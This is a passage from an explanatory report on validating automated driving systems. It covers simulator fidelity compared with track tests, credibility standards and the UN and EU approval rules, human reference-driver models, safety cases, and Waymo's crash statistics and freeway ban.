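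A tester could take the usual rate of giving way from road recordings and use a simulator only to measure how much that rate changes when the other car is automated. Suppose 80% of drivers give way to a human driver on the road, while participants in a simulator give way to a human driver in 60% of runs and to an automated car in 45%. Scaling the road figure by 45/60 gives an estimate of 60% for the automated car. This assumes that the lack of danger in the simulator reduces both rates by the same proportion. That assumption may be wrong if fear of injury keeps drivers from exploiting a cautious robotaxi on a real road.

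## How well simulation predicts the track and the road

Even if every simulated driver behaved exactly like a person, a simulator would still have to calculate what the ego vehicle's cameras see, how its brakes respond and how quickly its computer reacts. Errors in these calculations can hide real failures or produce ones that exist only in the simulator, as the failure searches showed. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the first problem false confidence and the second false alarms.

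### Sensors, motion, timing and software

| Source of error | Example at the crossing | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Simulated lidar returns fewer points from the other car than real lidar would | The ADS detects the car too late, a false alarm |
| Vehicle motion | Simulated brakes act at once, real ones after 0.2 seconds | The simulated car stops 2 m too early |
| Timing | The simulator pauses while the ADS computes | A slow computer has no consequences |
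| Software | The ADS runs on different hardware in the simulator | Data arrive at other moments, and the ADS may decide differently |

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and starts to brake at 4 m/s² to give way when it is 14 m from the conflict zone. It needs 12.5 m to stop, so in a simulation with instant brakes it stops 1.5 m short of the zone. If the real car's brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, it travels another 2 m and stops half a metre inside the zone.

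This simulator cannot support the claim that the car stops in time. It may be good enough to show that the ADS decides to give way, since that decision comes before the brakes act. It may also correctly show that a new version of the software brakes later than the old one, because the same 2 m are missing from both results. Engineers call a simulation's demonstrated fitness for a specific claim its credibility.

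The necessary checks also differ between parts of a simulation. Zhang's *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a University of Warwick report, treats traffic, the vehicle, its subsystems and its sensors separately. Comparing trajectories may be enough for traffic or a whole vehicle, while a camera model may also need a check on how realistic its images are. For buildings and other scenery, the report compares lidar scans of the real place with its digital copy.

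Testers can remove some errors by putting real equipment into the simulation. In software-in-the-loop testing, only the driving software is real. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical parts, such as the computer that will run the software. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives among virtual road users, as the Lincoln did in the Michigan crash-rate tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels do not specify which parts are real, so they describe each experiment by six components: the road and weather, other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its driving software. Testing a real car with simulated lidar data can provide good evidence about its stopping distances, but very little about whether it would detect a dark car at dusk.

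### The hesitating pedestrian

The most direct way to check a simulation is to run the same scenarios in it and on a track. Daniel Fremont and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and built a copy of it in the open-source LGSVL simulator. The test vehicle, a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's Apollo software, turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started across its path at 1 m/s, stopped partway and then walked on.

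The scenario had three parameters:

- the pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car began to move;
- the pedestrian walked 4 to 7 m before hesitating;
- the hesitation lasted 1 to 3 seconds.

The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, and its side is 0.95 m from its centre. A pedestrian at 2.4 m is therefore almost touching the car if they are in front of it, but more than a metre away from it if they are beside it.

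The researchers used the VerifAI toolkit to simulate 1,294 cases drawn from these ranges, and 2% violated the requirement. They chose seven cases for the track. Two had failed, three were marginal (safe, but close to failures) and two were robustly safe (surrounded only by safe cases). They left out a second group of failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce it.

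On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The equipment could not start itself at the right moment, so a person triggered it when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half a day for about 25 runs.

| Simulated result | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
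| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Simulation predicted that eight runs would be unsafe, and five were, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Simulation predicted that 15 runs would be safe, and 14 were.

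These samples are small. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 24% to 91% for the first share and 68% to nearly 100% for the second. But the runs were repeats of only seven tests, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even so, the simulation's verdicts seem to have had some predictive value. If they had been unrelated to the track results, 23 independent runs would have matched them this well less than 1% of the time.

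Using a simulator to find failures to test on a track is easier than using it to decide which scenarios need no track test. If the failure rates from the track held for all 1,294 cases, five in eight of the 2% that failed in simulation would also fail on the track, or about 1.3% of all cases. One in 15 of the 98% that passed in simulation would fail on the track, or 6.5% of all cases. Simulation would therefore have missed about five of every six track failures.

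The true share is probably lower, because ten of the 15 "safe" runs came from marginal cases and the only failure was among them. None of the five runs of the robustly safe cases failed. But even if such cases failed 45% of the time, five runs would all be safe one time in twenty.

The failure that simulation missed was a near miss. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven tests, but on the track it came within 1.94 m. The researchers replayed the car's data and found that its planner had switched between yielding and going first. They attribute four of the six unsafe runs to this kind of switching. In a fifth, the car wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. The collision happened after the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

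### Why the runs differed

Part of the difference came from errors in running the track tests. If a person triggers the dummy half a second late, for example, the scenario changes slightly. To separate such errors from the simulator's own, the researchers measured what the dummy did in four track runs, then simulated each run again five times with identical settings.

The researchers compared the car's paths in two ways. The Skorokhod distance measures the largest deviation between two paths, counting both position in metres and timing in seconds. For example, the distance is 1 if two otherwise identical paths are 1 m apart at one point, or if one runs 1 second behind the other throughout. Dynamic time warping averages the deviation over the whole path.

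| Paths compared | Worst deviation | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A track run and its simulations | 5.1 to 10.9 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Identical simulations with each other | 1.1 to 3.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

A large gap remained after the correction. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model the slight uphill slope well. Apollo also failed to start from the real car's position in the simulator, so the researchers had to move the car a little.

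The second row shows a different problem, which is variation between identical runs. The simulator is deterministic, so Apollo or its connection to the simulator must have caused the variation. Search methods commonly assume that the same inputs always produce the same run, and this result breaks that assumption. A tester who simulates each scenario once may record a pass when another identical run would fail. The researchers suggest that scenarios with little variation are more likely to reproduce on the track, and that large variation may indicate that the ADS is too sensitive.

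A small Skorokhod distance would let engineers carry a formal requirement over from simulation to reality by adding a margin. The worst deviation was 5 m, so the simulated car would have to stay roughly 7.5 m from the pedestrian to guarantee 2.5 m on the track. It came closer in all seven tests. The researchers conclude that their simulation was not accurate enough for such guarantees.

The track is also a simplified version of the road. The dummy resembles a person to the car's sensors, but it cannot respond to the car inching forward by stepping back. The UN rules described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* therefore call for evidence that track and road tests, as well as simulations, are credible.

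### Newer comparisons

The Lincoln ran a January 2019 version of Apollo, the latest its hardware supported. Driving software and simulators have changed greatly since then, so the figures of five in eight and 14 in 15 should not be applied to a current system.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully real tests. The study used a small-scale vehicle with a camera and lidar, driving indoors among real obstacles, and tested both a modular and an end-to-end ADS. The software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop set-ups simplified important aspects of real motion and sensing. Mixed reality, which combines physical driving with virtual objects, made perception more realistic without making the tests less safe. The set-ups would plausibly rank the same way for full-size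 cars, but the differences between them may not be the same size, since a model car has different tyres, brakes and speeds.

*Sim2Val*, the method that uses real driving to correct simulated averages, also provides a way to express how useful a simulator is for one measurement. Its benefit depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and real results for the same scenarios. With n paired runs and k further simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls by this share:

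reduction = k/(k + n) × ρ²

If simulated runs are plentiful, a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results removes about 81% of the variance, so each real run is as informative as about five without simulation. A correlation of 0.5 removes only 25%. The same simulator could easily have a correlation of 0.9 for distance from the centre of the lane and 0.5 for the gap left to a pedestrian. Training a function to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scenario can often raise the correlation, though this uses up some of the paired runs. The researchers stress that rare outcomes and known failures need separate tests.

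*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) surveyed practitioners, who warned in about half of the follow-up responses that simulation may miss real conditions such as changing light and sensor noise. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and 94% of them reported some way of measuring it or checking a remedy. But only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as image quality together with the vehicle's behaviour. Making simulated images look more like photographs does not by itself show that the ADS brakes at the same moment in simulation as in reality.

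### Simulators built from recorded drives

Many newer simulators produce their images from recordings instead of hand-built 3D models. One technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a cloud of small, blurred, coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until images rendered from them match the recorded ones, and can then render the street from positions the camera never occupied. A generative world model is instead a neural network, trained on many drives, that predicts the next sensor data from the previous data and the ego vehicle's actions. Waymo uses a generative model to fill in views that reconstruction alone cannot provide.

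Suppose a hedge at the crossing hid part of the other road throughout the recorded drive. If the simulated ego vehicle edges forward, its cameras should see past the hedge to road that was never recorded. A reconstruction shows a hole or a smear there, while a world model may show an empty road or an approaching car, either of which can look convincing. The test result then depends on how often the model generates a car, and realistic images are no evidence that the rate is right.

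These simulators nevertheless make it possible to test software that drives directly from camera images. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), written by the organisers of two public benchmarks, describes how such tests have developed. NAVSIM, the older benchmark, takes the path that an ADS plans at one moment of a recorded drive, simulates it for a few seconds without letting the ADS replan, and scores safety, comfort and progress. In the paper's example, the human driver was travelling at 100 km/h. A plan to slow to 70 km/h and stay in the lane is on average 18.75 m from the human driver's position but scores 0.70 out of 1, while a plan to swerve 1.8 m off the road is on average only 0.90 m away and scores zero.

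Because the ADS plans only once, this version of NAVSIM cannot test whether the ADS recovers from its own mistakes. A later version, called pseudo-simulation, uses Gaussian splatting to prepare views from other positions, directions and speeds. It gives the most weight to the views closest to where the ADS would probably have ended up. This saves a great deal of computing, but the test still does not follow the full chain of the ADS's decisions.

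KE:SAI announced the AlpaSim challenge in September 2026 with NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong's OpenDriveLab. In this full closed-loop test, the simulator renders new images after each action. The test uses thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. An entry must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds. NAVSIM had no such limits, so a planner could score well there even if it was too slow for a real car. If planning takes half a second, a car moving at 10 m/s travels 5 m before it can respond to new sensor data.

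The limits address part of the timing error, and the unpublished scenes make it harder to tune an ADS to the test, but neither shows that the ranking would be the same on real roads. Researchers would have to drive several of the entries in real cars and compare the rankings to find out. KE:SAI has a research vehicle for real-world tests, though checking ordinary driving with one vehicle would be much easier than checking collisions.

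### Standards for a credible simulation

In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported the publication of ISO/PAS 34506, which sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment. Experts from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work. The standard covers how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. In tests of the crossing, a simulator may reproduce braking accurately on dry roads (performance), lose that accuracy after an unchecked update (process), or give a wrong result because a tester used it for a wet road (usage).

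ISO's scope for qualification excludes the assessment of individual models, such as those for a sensor or for the vehicle's motion, and of the ADS itself. A manufacturer therefore still needs separate evidence that its brake model is accurate.

The standard can support an application under UN Regulation 185, the new UN rules for approving ADSs, but does not replace the regulation's requirements. The rules will count as adopted in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object (United Nations, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate, among other things, that their virtual tests are credible (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

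The European Union has had detailed credibility rules in its regulation on fully automated vehicles since 2022. They name five properties of a simulation: what it can do and with what risks, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the ADS and its operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer has to:

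1. state what the simulation is for, with its assumptions and limitations;
2. check the code and the numerical errors, and find out which parameters affect the results most;
3. compare simulated and real results, using measures and thresholds that it has justified for the purpose of the test;
4. estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin.

Suppose the error in the simulated post-encroachment time (PET) at the crossing is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. If the real PET must be at least 1.5 seconds, the manufacturer could require 1.9 seconds in simulation. A run exactly on that limit would then have about a 2.5% chance of falling short in reality. The earlier run with a PET of 1.8 seconds would no longer pass.

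The assessment sets an "envelope" of conditions in which the manufacturer may use the simulation as evidence. The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulator that produced such evidence and be able to rerun random models with identical results. The approval authority examines the documents and may carry out physical tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking but left these principles unchanged.

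UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, contains much the same principles, but most are worded as recommendations. If virtual tests do not replicate physical ones well enough, the assessor may ask for either to be repeated, and the manufacturer has to explain the difference.

The EU text does not say how small the difference between simulation and reality must be. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London of rFpro, which sells simulation software, explains that the draft UN rules also set no level of fidelity and instead require quality in proportion to the risk. This is sensible, since an error of 0.5 m matters far more beside a pedestrian than on an empty motorway. But the manufacturer then proposes the threshold that its own simulator has to meet, so the approval authority needs enough expertise to reject a lenient one. According to GlobalAutoRegs'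 *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, a UN workshop in May 2026 listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that governments still need to agree on for wider uses of virtual testing.

### From checked scenarios to unchecked ones

A manufacturer wants to rely on simulation in millions of scenarios but can compare it with reality in perhaps a few hundred. The EU rules require the checked scenarios to be "sufficient" for the simulator to perform the same way in the others, but do not specify how to demonstrate this.

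For some parts of a simulator, it is reasonable to infer accuracy in untested conditions from tests in similar ones. If the brake model matches the real car's stopping distance from 8 m/s and 12 m/s on a dry road, it will almost certainly be close at 10 m/s, because stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. The same tests provide no evidence about a wet road, where the grip of the tyres may limit braking.

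The ADS's decisions are less predictable. Suppose the ADS gives way when the other car starts less than 37 m from the conflict zone and goes first otherwise. If the simulated position of that car can be wrong by up to 0.5 m either way, simulation and reality can disagree when the car starts between 36.5 and 37.5 m away. That is 3% of a range from 20 to 50 m, so a random check would usually find good agreement. But failures are likely to lie close to such a boundary, so many of the results from a program that searches for failures could be wrong. The marginal case that nearly ended in a collision at GoMentum may be an example, since the planner was switching between yielding and going.

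A tester can measure how often simulation and track results agree by choosing track tests at random from the scenarios the vehicle passed in simulation and recording the predictions beforehand. If 300 such tests all match the predictions, the disagreement rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes 12 days at 25 runs a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 120 days, and even then one wrong pass in 1,000 could mean far more crashes than a target of one per million encounters allows.

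Agreement between simulated and real pass/fail results cannot justify a claim about very rare crashes. The manufacturer also has to explain why the simulator should be right in cases nobody checked, for example by measuring brake delays and detection distances separately and showing how errors in each would change the result. This works well for a delay of 0.2 seconds, which an engineer can measure and add to the model, but it does not cover effects nobody thought to include, such as low sun reflecting off a wet road into the camera.

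## Human reference drivers, safety cases and approval rules

With an accurate simulator, engineers can measure how often an ADS crashes in a set of scenarios. They still need a standard for how many crashes are acceptable, which developers and regulators usually base on human driving.

How safe an automated driving system must be depends on which human driver it is compared with. If 2% of the drivers at a crossing are drunk or distracted and they cause half of all crashes there, a system that crashes as often as the average driver would crash about twice as often as a sober, attentive driver.

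Police records make the average driver's accident rate fairly easy to measure. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, reports that the European Union's 2022 regulation sets its target as an accident rate per hour. But the survey says it is hard to prove that a particular system meets such a target in its own operational design domain (ODD), partly because of the number of miles needed.

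A reference driver is a model of human driving that testers use as a standard for individual encounters. If the reference driver would have avoided a collision, the automated driving system (ADS) should avoid it too. UN rules require an ADS to match a "competent and careful" human driver, and applying that standard requires specific reaction times and braking rates.

### The driver models in Regulation 157

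UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Such a system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation provides two driver models for deciding which collisions are preventable. The models apply when another car cuts in, when the car in front brakes, and when the car in front changes lanes and reveals a slower vehicle.

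One of the models, from Japan, uses fixed reaction times. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The driver notices the other car once its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane.
2. Recognising the risk takes 0.4 seconds. The model counts a cut-in as dangerous only if time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds.
3. The driver takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s².

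Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and the other car at 19 m/s, and the gap is 11.5 m when the other car drifts past the 0.375 m limit. The time to collision (TTC) is then 1.9 seconds.

| Time | What the model driver does | Gap | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Notices the drift | 11.5 m | 6.0 m/s |
| 1.15 s | Starts to brake | 4.6 m | 6.0 m/s |
| 1.75 s | Reaches full braking | 1.5 m | 3.7 m/s |
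| 2.24 s | Matches the other car's speed | 0.5 m | 0 m/s |

The model driver avoids the collision by half a metre, so an ADS that hit the other car would fail. With a starting gap of 10.5 m, the model driver would crash too, and the regulation would treat the collision as unpreventable.

The European Commission's research centre developed the alternative model, which rates danger on a sliding scale instead of setting a single point at which a situation becomes dangerous. The model brakes gently at first, then harder as the rating rises.

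In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) examine how competent and careful the two models are. They conclude that the models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them, and that they do not properly reflect how urgent a situation is. The Japanese model, for example, has the driver wait 1.15 seconds whether the other car drifts across slowly or swerves. The researchers recommend testing such models on recorded near-crashes by checking what each model would have done in the driver's place.

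Whether a collision counts as preventable also depends on how the scenario is described. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) ran the driver models in recorded scenarios and in simplified versions of them, and found that the choice of parameters changed the results. In the example above, the other car holds its speed. If its driver braked at just 2 m/s² while cutting in, the model driver would hit it, and the collision would be classed as unpreventable instead of preventable.

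Neither model would help at the unsignalled crossing. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises existing reference drivers as rule-based and limited to encounters between one and three road users. It proposes learning a reference driver from a large set of human driving data collected in the ADS's ODD. Such a model could cover more situations, but it would also learn people's bad habits unless someone decided which drivers were competent and careful enough to learn from.

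### Waymo's attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), the reference driver that Waymo uses in city traffic. NIEON is sober and always watches the road. No real driver always does, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver.

The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear:

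response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first sign of a surprising event, such as a car starting to drift, until the event has fully developed. Waymo's researchers estimated the relationship from recordings of people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began.

To see the effect, take the same cut-in and the same braking as before, with an intercept of 0.5 seconds and a slope of 0.8. (These two values are for illustration.)

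| Cut-in | Ramp-up time | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden swerve | 0.3 s | 0.74 s | Avoids the car by 3.0 m |
| Slow drift | 1.0 s | 1.30 s | Hits the car at 2.3 m/s |

Lowering the intercept to 0.4 seconds would let the model driver avoid the drifting car by about 0.2 m, so a change of a tenth of a second can determine whether an ADS that hits the car has done worse than the standard. Waymo chooses the intercept itself. It uses a lower one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so the ADS has to match a driver who reacts faster. Waymo says it tightens both intercepts over time.

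The model also has an advantage over human drivers, who have to choose a response without knowing how it will turn out. Waymo simulates three responses (braking alone, swerving left and swerving right) and keeps the one with the best outcome.

Waymo compares its ADS with this driver across groups of similar scenarios, such as those in which a vehicle crosses the ego vehicle's path. In each group, the ADS must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the reference driver. If the reference driver crashes in 20 of 100 scenarios and the ADS in 18, the ADS passes on collisions, even if the reference driver would have avoided six of those 18 crashes. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating the reference driver in every variation is impractical. The separate groups at least prevent good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists.

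A serious injury event is a collision whose estimated probability of serious injury exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so the results are not a crash rate. The scenarios include only conflicts started by other road users. The method leaves out sensor failures and does not estimate whether a car that brakes hard for one road user will be hit by another. Waymo uses other methods for faults in its own system, including hazard analysis and simulated deployments based on recorded driving.

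### Reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo's best-known comparison with human drivers is *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021). John Scanlon and colleagues started with all fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its first driverless taxis. They kept the 72 crashes in which a passenger vehicle was among the first to collide and for which they had enough information and a map.

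The researchers reconstructed how the vehicles had moved before impact, then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's ADS. The initiator is the road user whose unexpected action, such as running a red light, started the conflict, and the responder is the one who had to react.

| Role of the ADS | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
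| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the ADS from behind.

The perfect score for initiators is weak evidence. Each crash began with a serious human mistake, and an ADS that obeys the speed limit and traffic lights will avoid many of those mistakes. An ADS may also make mistakes that no person would, and a collection of human crashes does not include those.

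The responder results have a selection problem too. Suppose two drivers each fail to avoid one conflict in 100, at random. If a researcher collects 100 conflicts in which the first driver failed and puts the second driver in the same situations, the second will avoid about 99 of them. The second driver would look much safer, although both are equally safe. Real failures are not purely random, because some conflicts are hard for everyone, but the selection still favours any replacement driver.

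The reference driver is a fairer comparison because it gets the same advantage. In a 2022 follow-up study, Scanlon and colleagues put both drivers in the responder role. The reference driver prevented 62.5% of the collisions and reduced serious injury risk by 84%, compared with 75% and 93% for Waymo's ADS. Waymo's lead is much smaller than the 82% of collisions avoided would suggest. Even if the study had used all 39 responder cases, the difference would be about five collisions.

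Waymo also designed the ADS, the reference driver and the simulator. Outsiders can examine the reasoning in the published method, but they cannot rerun the ADS. An independent laboratory could answer much of the objection by repeating the test with crashes from another city that Waymo's engineers had not seen.

### Building a safety case

No test described so far can show by itself that an ADS is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument that connects the separate results. It starts with a claim that the system is free of unreasonable risk, divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one. For the crossing, part of it might look like this:

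| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS detects approaching cars in time | Road recordings and track tests | A hedge or low sun |
| It chooses safe gaps | Closed-loop simulation, with some scenarios repeated on a track | Simulated drivers who give way too readily |
| The car stops as predicted | Braking tests on a track | Worn tyres on a wet road |
| Real crossings resemble the simulated ones | Road data, including data collected after launch | New habits among human drivers |

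The claims depend on one another. If the simulation assumes that the ADS detects cars at 60 m but the real distance is 40 m, the evidence about gaps is also wrong. An assessor therefore has to check both whether each test went well and whether its assumptions match the findings of the other tests.

Waymo's collision tests combine track driving with simulation. Test drivers perform a manoeuvre safely on a track while a car records the sensor data. Engineers may then change the positions or speeds of the other road users in simulation to make the conflict urgent. They create some scenarios entirely in simulation, such as those at high speed or with light rail vehicles. In these tests, Waymo judges new software only by its results in simulation, and it uses track tests to check that the simulator reproduces the same outcomes.

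Evidence from road testing can also include simulation results. When a test driver takes over, nobody sees what the ADS would have done next. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), Waymo simulated how those events would have continued and reported the predicted contacts alongside the real ones. This is better than ignoring those events, but the predictions depend on how the simulated road users respond.

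### The rules voted in June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted on two sets of rules that make the safety case central, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which includes reports from the negotiations, records that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests. A manufacturer must show that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, record safety-relevant data on the vehicle, and report on performance after launch.

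The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation have closely aligned technical requirements but different legal effects. Countries that apply a UN Regulation are bound by it and recognise one another's approvals (Inside Global Tech, 2026). The European Union, Japan and South Korea use this system. A Global Technical Regulation is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law. It is the option available to the United States, China and Canada.

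The global regulation was established on 24 June 2026. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted for it, including the European Union, China and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, starting a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. It will not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it from that date. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice sets the later date.

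In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the vote but called the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

### One standard, several methods

The rules do not say how to measure a competent and careful driver. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (May 2026) proposed that manufacturers explain how they interpret the phrase, using either a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach. A later amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that no approach is presumed better and that manufacturers may use more than one. It also calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers.

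A behaviour-based approach might list what a careful driver does at the crossing, such as slowing down where a hedge blocks the view, and check whether the ADS does the same. This could catch an ADS that approaches too fast but happens to meet no one. A reference driver is better suited to assessing how the ADS handles the emergency when someone does appear.

The flexibility is reasonable as long as the only driver models in UN rules cover three motorway situations and have known faults. But it lets two manufacturers apply different standards under the same wording, and the cut-in example showed how much a tenth of a second can matter. An approval authority could reduce the problem by asking each manufacturer to report results for several response times instead of one.

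### Who chooses the confirmatory tests

A manufacturer selects most of the scenarios in its safety case. The approval authority then runs or requests some confirmatory tests. In 2026, negotiators disagreed about how to describe the authority's freedom to choose these tests.

In *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE International proposed that the rules explicitly allow an assessor to identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. The assessor could also vary starting conditions and parameter ranges, and consider what the automated driving system does outside its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. The extra tests would follow agreed protocols, and the variations would have to be reasonable and within what the test tools can do.

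The European Commission's proposal, in *ADS* (2026), bases the tests on the ADS feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor may use the manufacturer's safety claims and system description to select the tests. Tests may extend beyond the ODD, but virtual tests should stay within the simulator's capabilities.

If assessors choose tests mainly from the safety case, they may repeat its omissions. For example, the safety case will not include a driver who brakes, hesitates and accelerates at the crossing if the manufacturer never considered one. Assessors who choose tests freely may pick conditions in which nobody has checked the simulator, and would then need a track test.

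Choosing tests at random would not help much either. If an ADS fails in 1% of scenarios, 20 randomly chosen tests have an 82% chance of finding no failures. An assessor with time for only 20 tests should look for gaps in the argument and test those. This requires people who understand the system nearly as well as its developers.

### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Once vehicles are on the road, developers can count crashes directly. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, *Fortune* reported in November 2026.

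Waymo set out its method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). The researchers calculated Waymo's crashes per mile and compared them with human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes in the same areas. They adjusted the human figures to match where Waymo's cars drive and to allow for unreported injury crashes.

Chance accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty in this result. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles on these roads, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave Waymo with about 194. The random error in a count of 194 is about 7%, which would shift the reduction by only one or two percentage points.

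The human benchmark is more uncertain. It describes average traffic, including drunk drivers and old cars. If sober, attentive drivers in modern cars had half as many injury crashes, the reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. The advantage would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times too high. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police reports, and also compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars. This partly answers the objection, although Waymo took part in that study as well.

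In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman and William Widen argue that a low average risk is not enough, because a vehicle can still drive negligently or shift risk onto particular groups of people. The comparison also provides much less evidence about deaths, which are too rare to compare reliably over this many miles.

These figures are good evidence that the fleet has had fewer injury crashes than ordinary traffic in the same areas. They do not show whether Waymo's simulations predicted this, because the road record would be the same if the simulations had forecast twice as many crashes or half as many. To check the simulations, Waymo would have to publish a predicted crash rate before releasing new software and compare it with the actual rate afterwards.

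### Cars in closed lanes

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, despite the company's good crash record. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on a California freeway, and the next day another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere but continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

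The DMV called the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. Both the ban and the 82% figure can be justified, because a car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone puts them in serious danger but adds nothing to a count of injury crashes.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 earlier incursions into construction zones. Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo said the ADS had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

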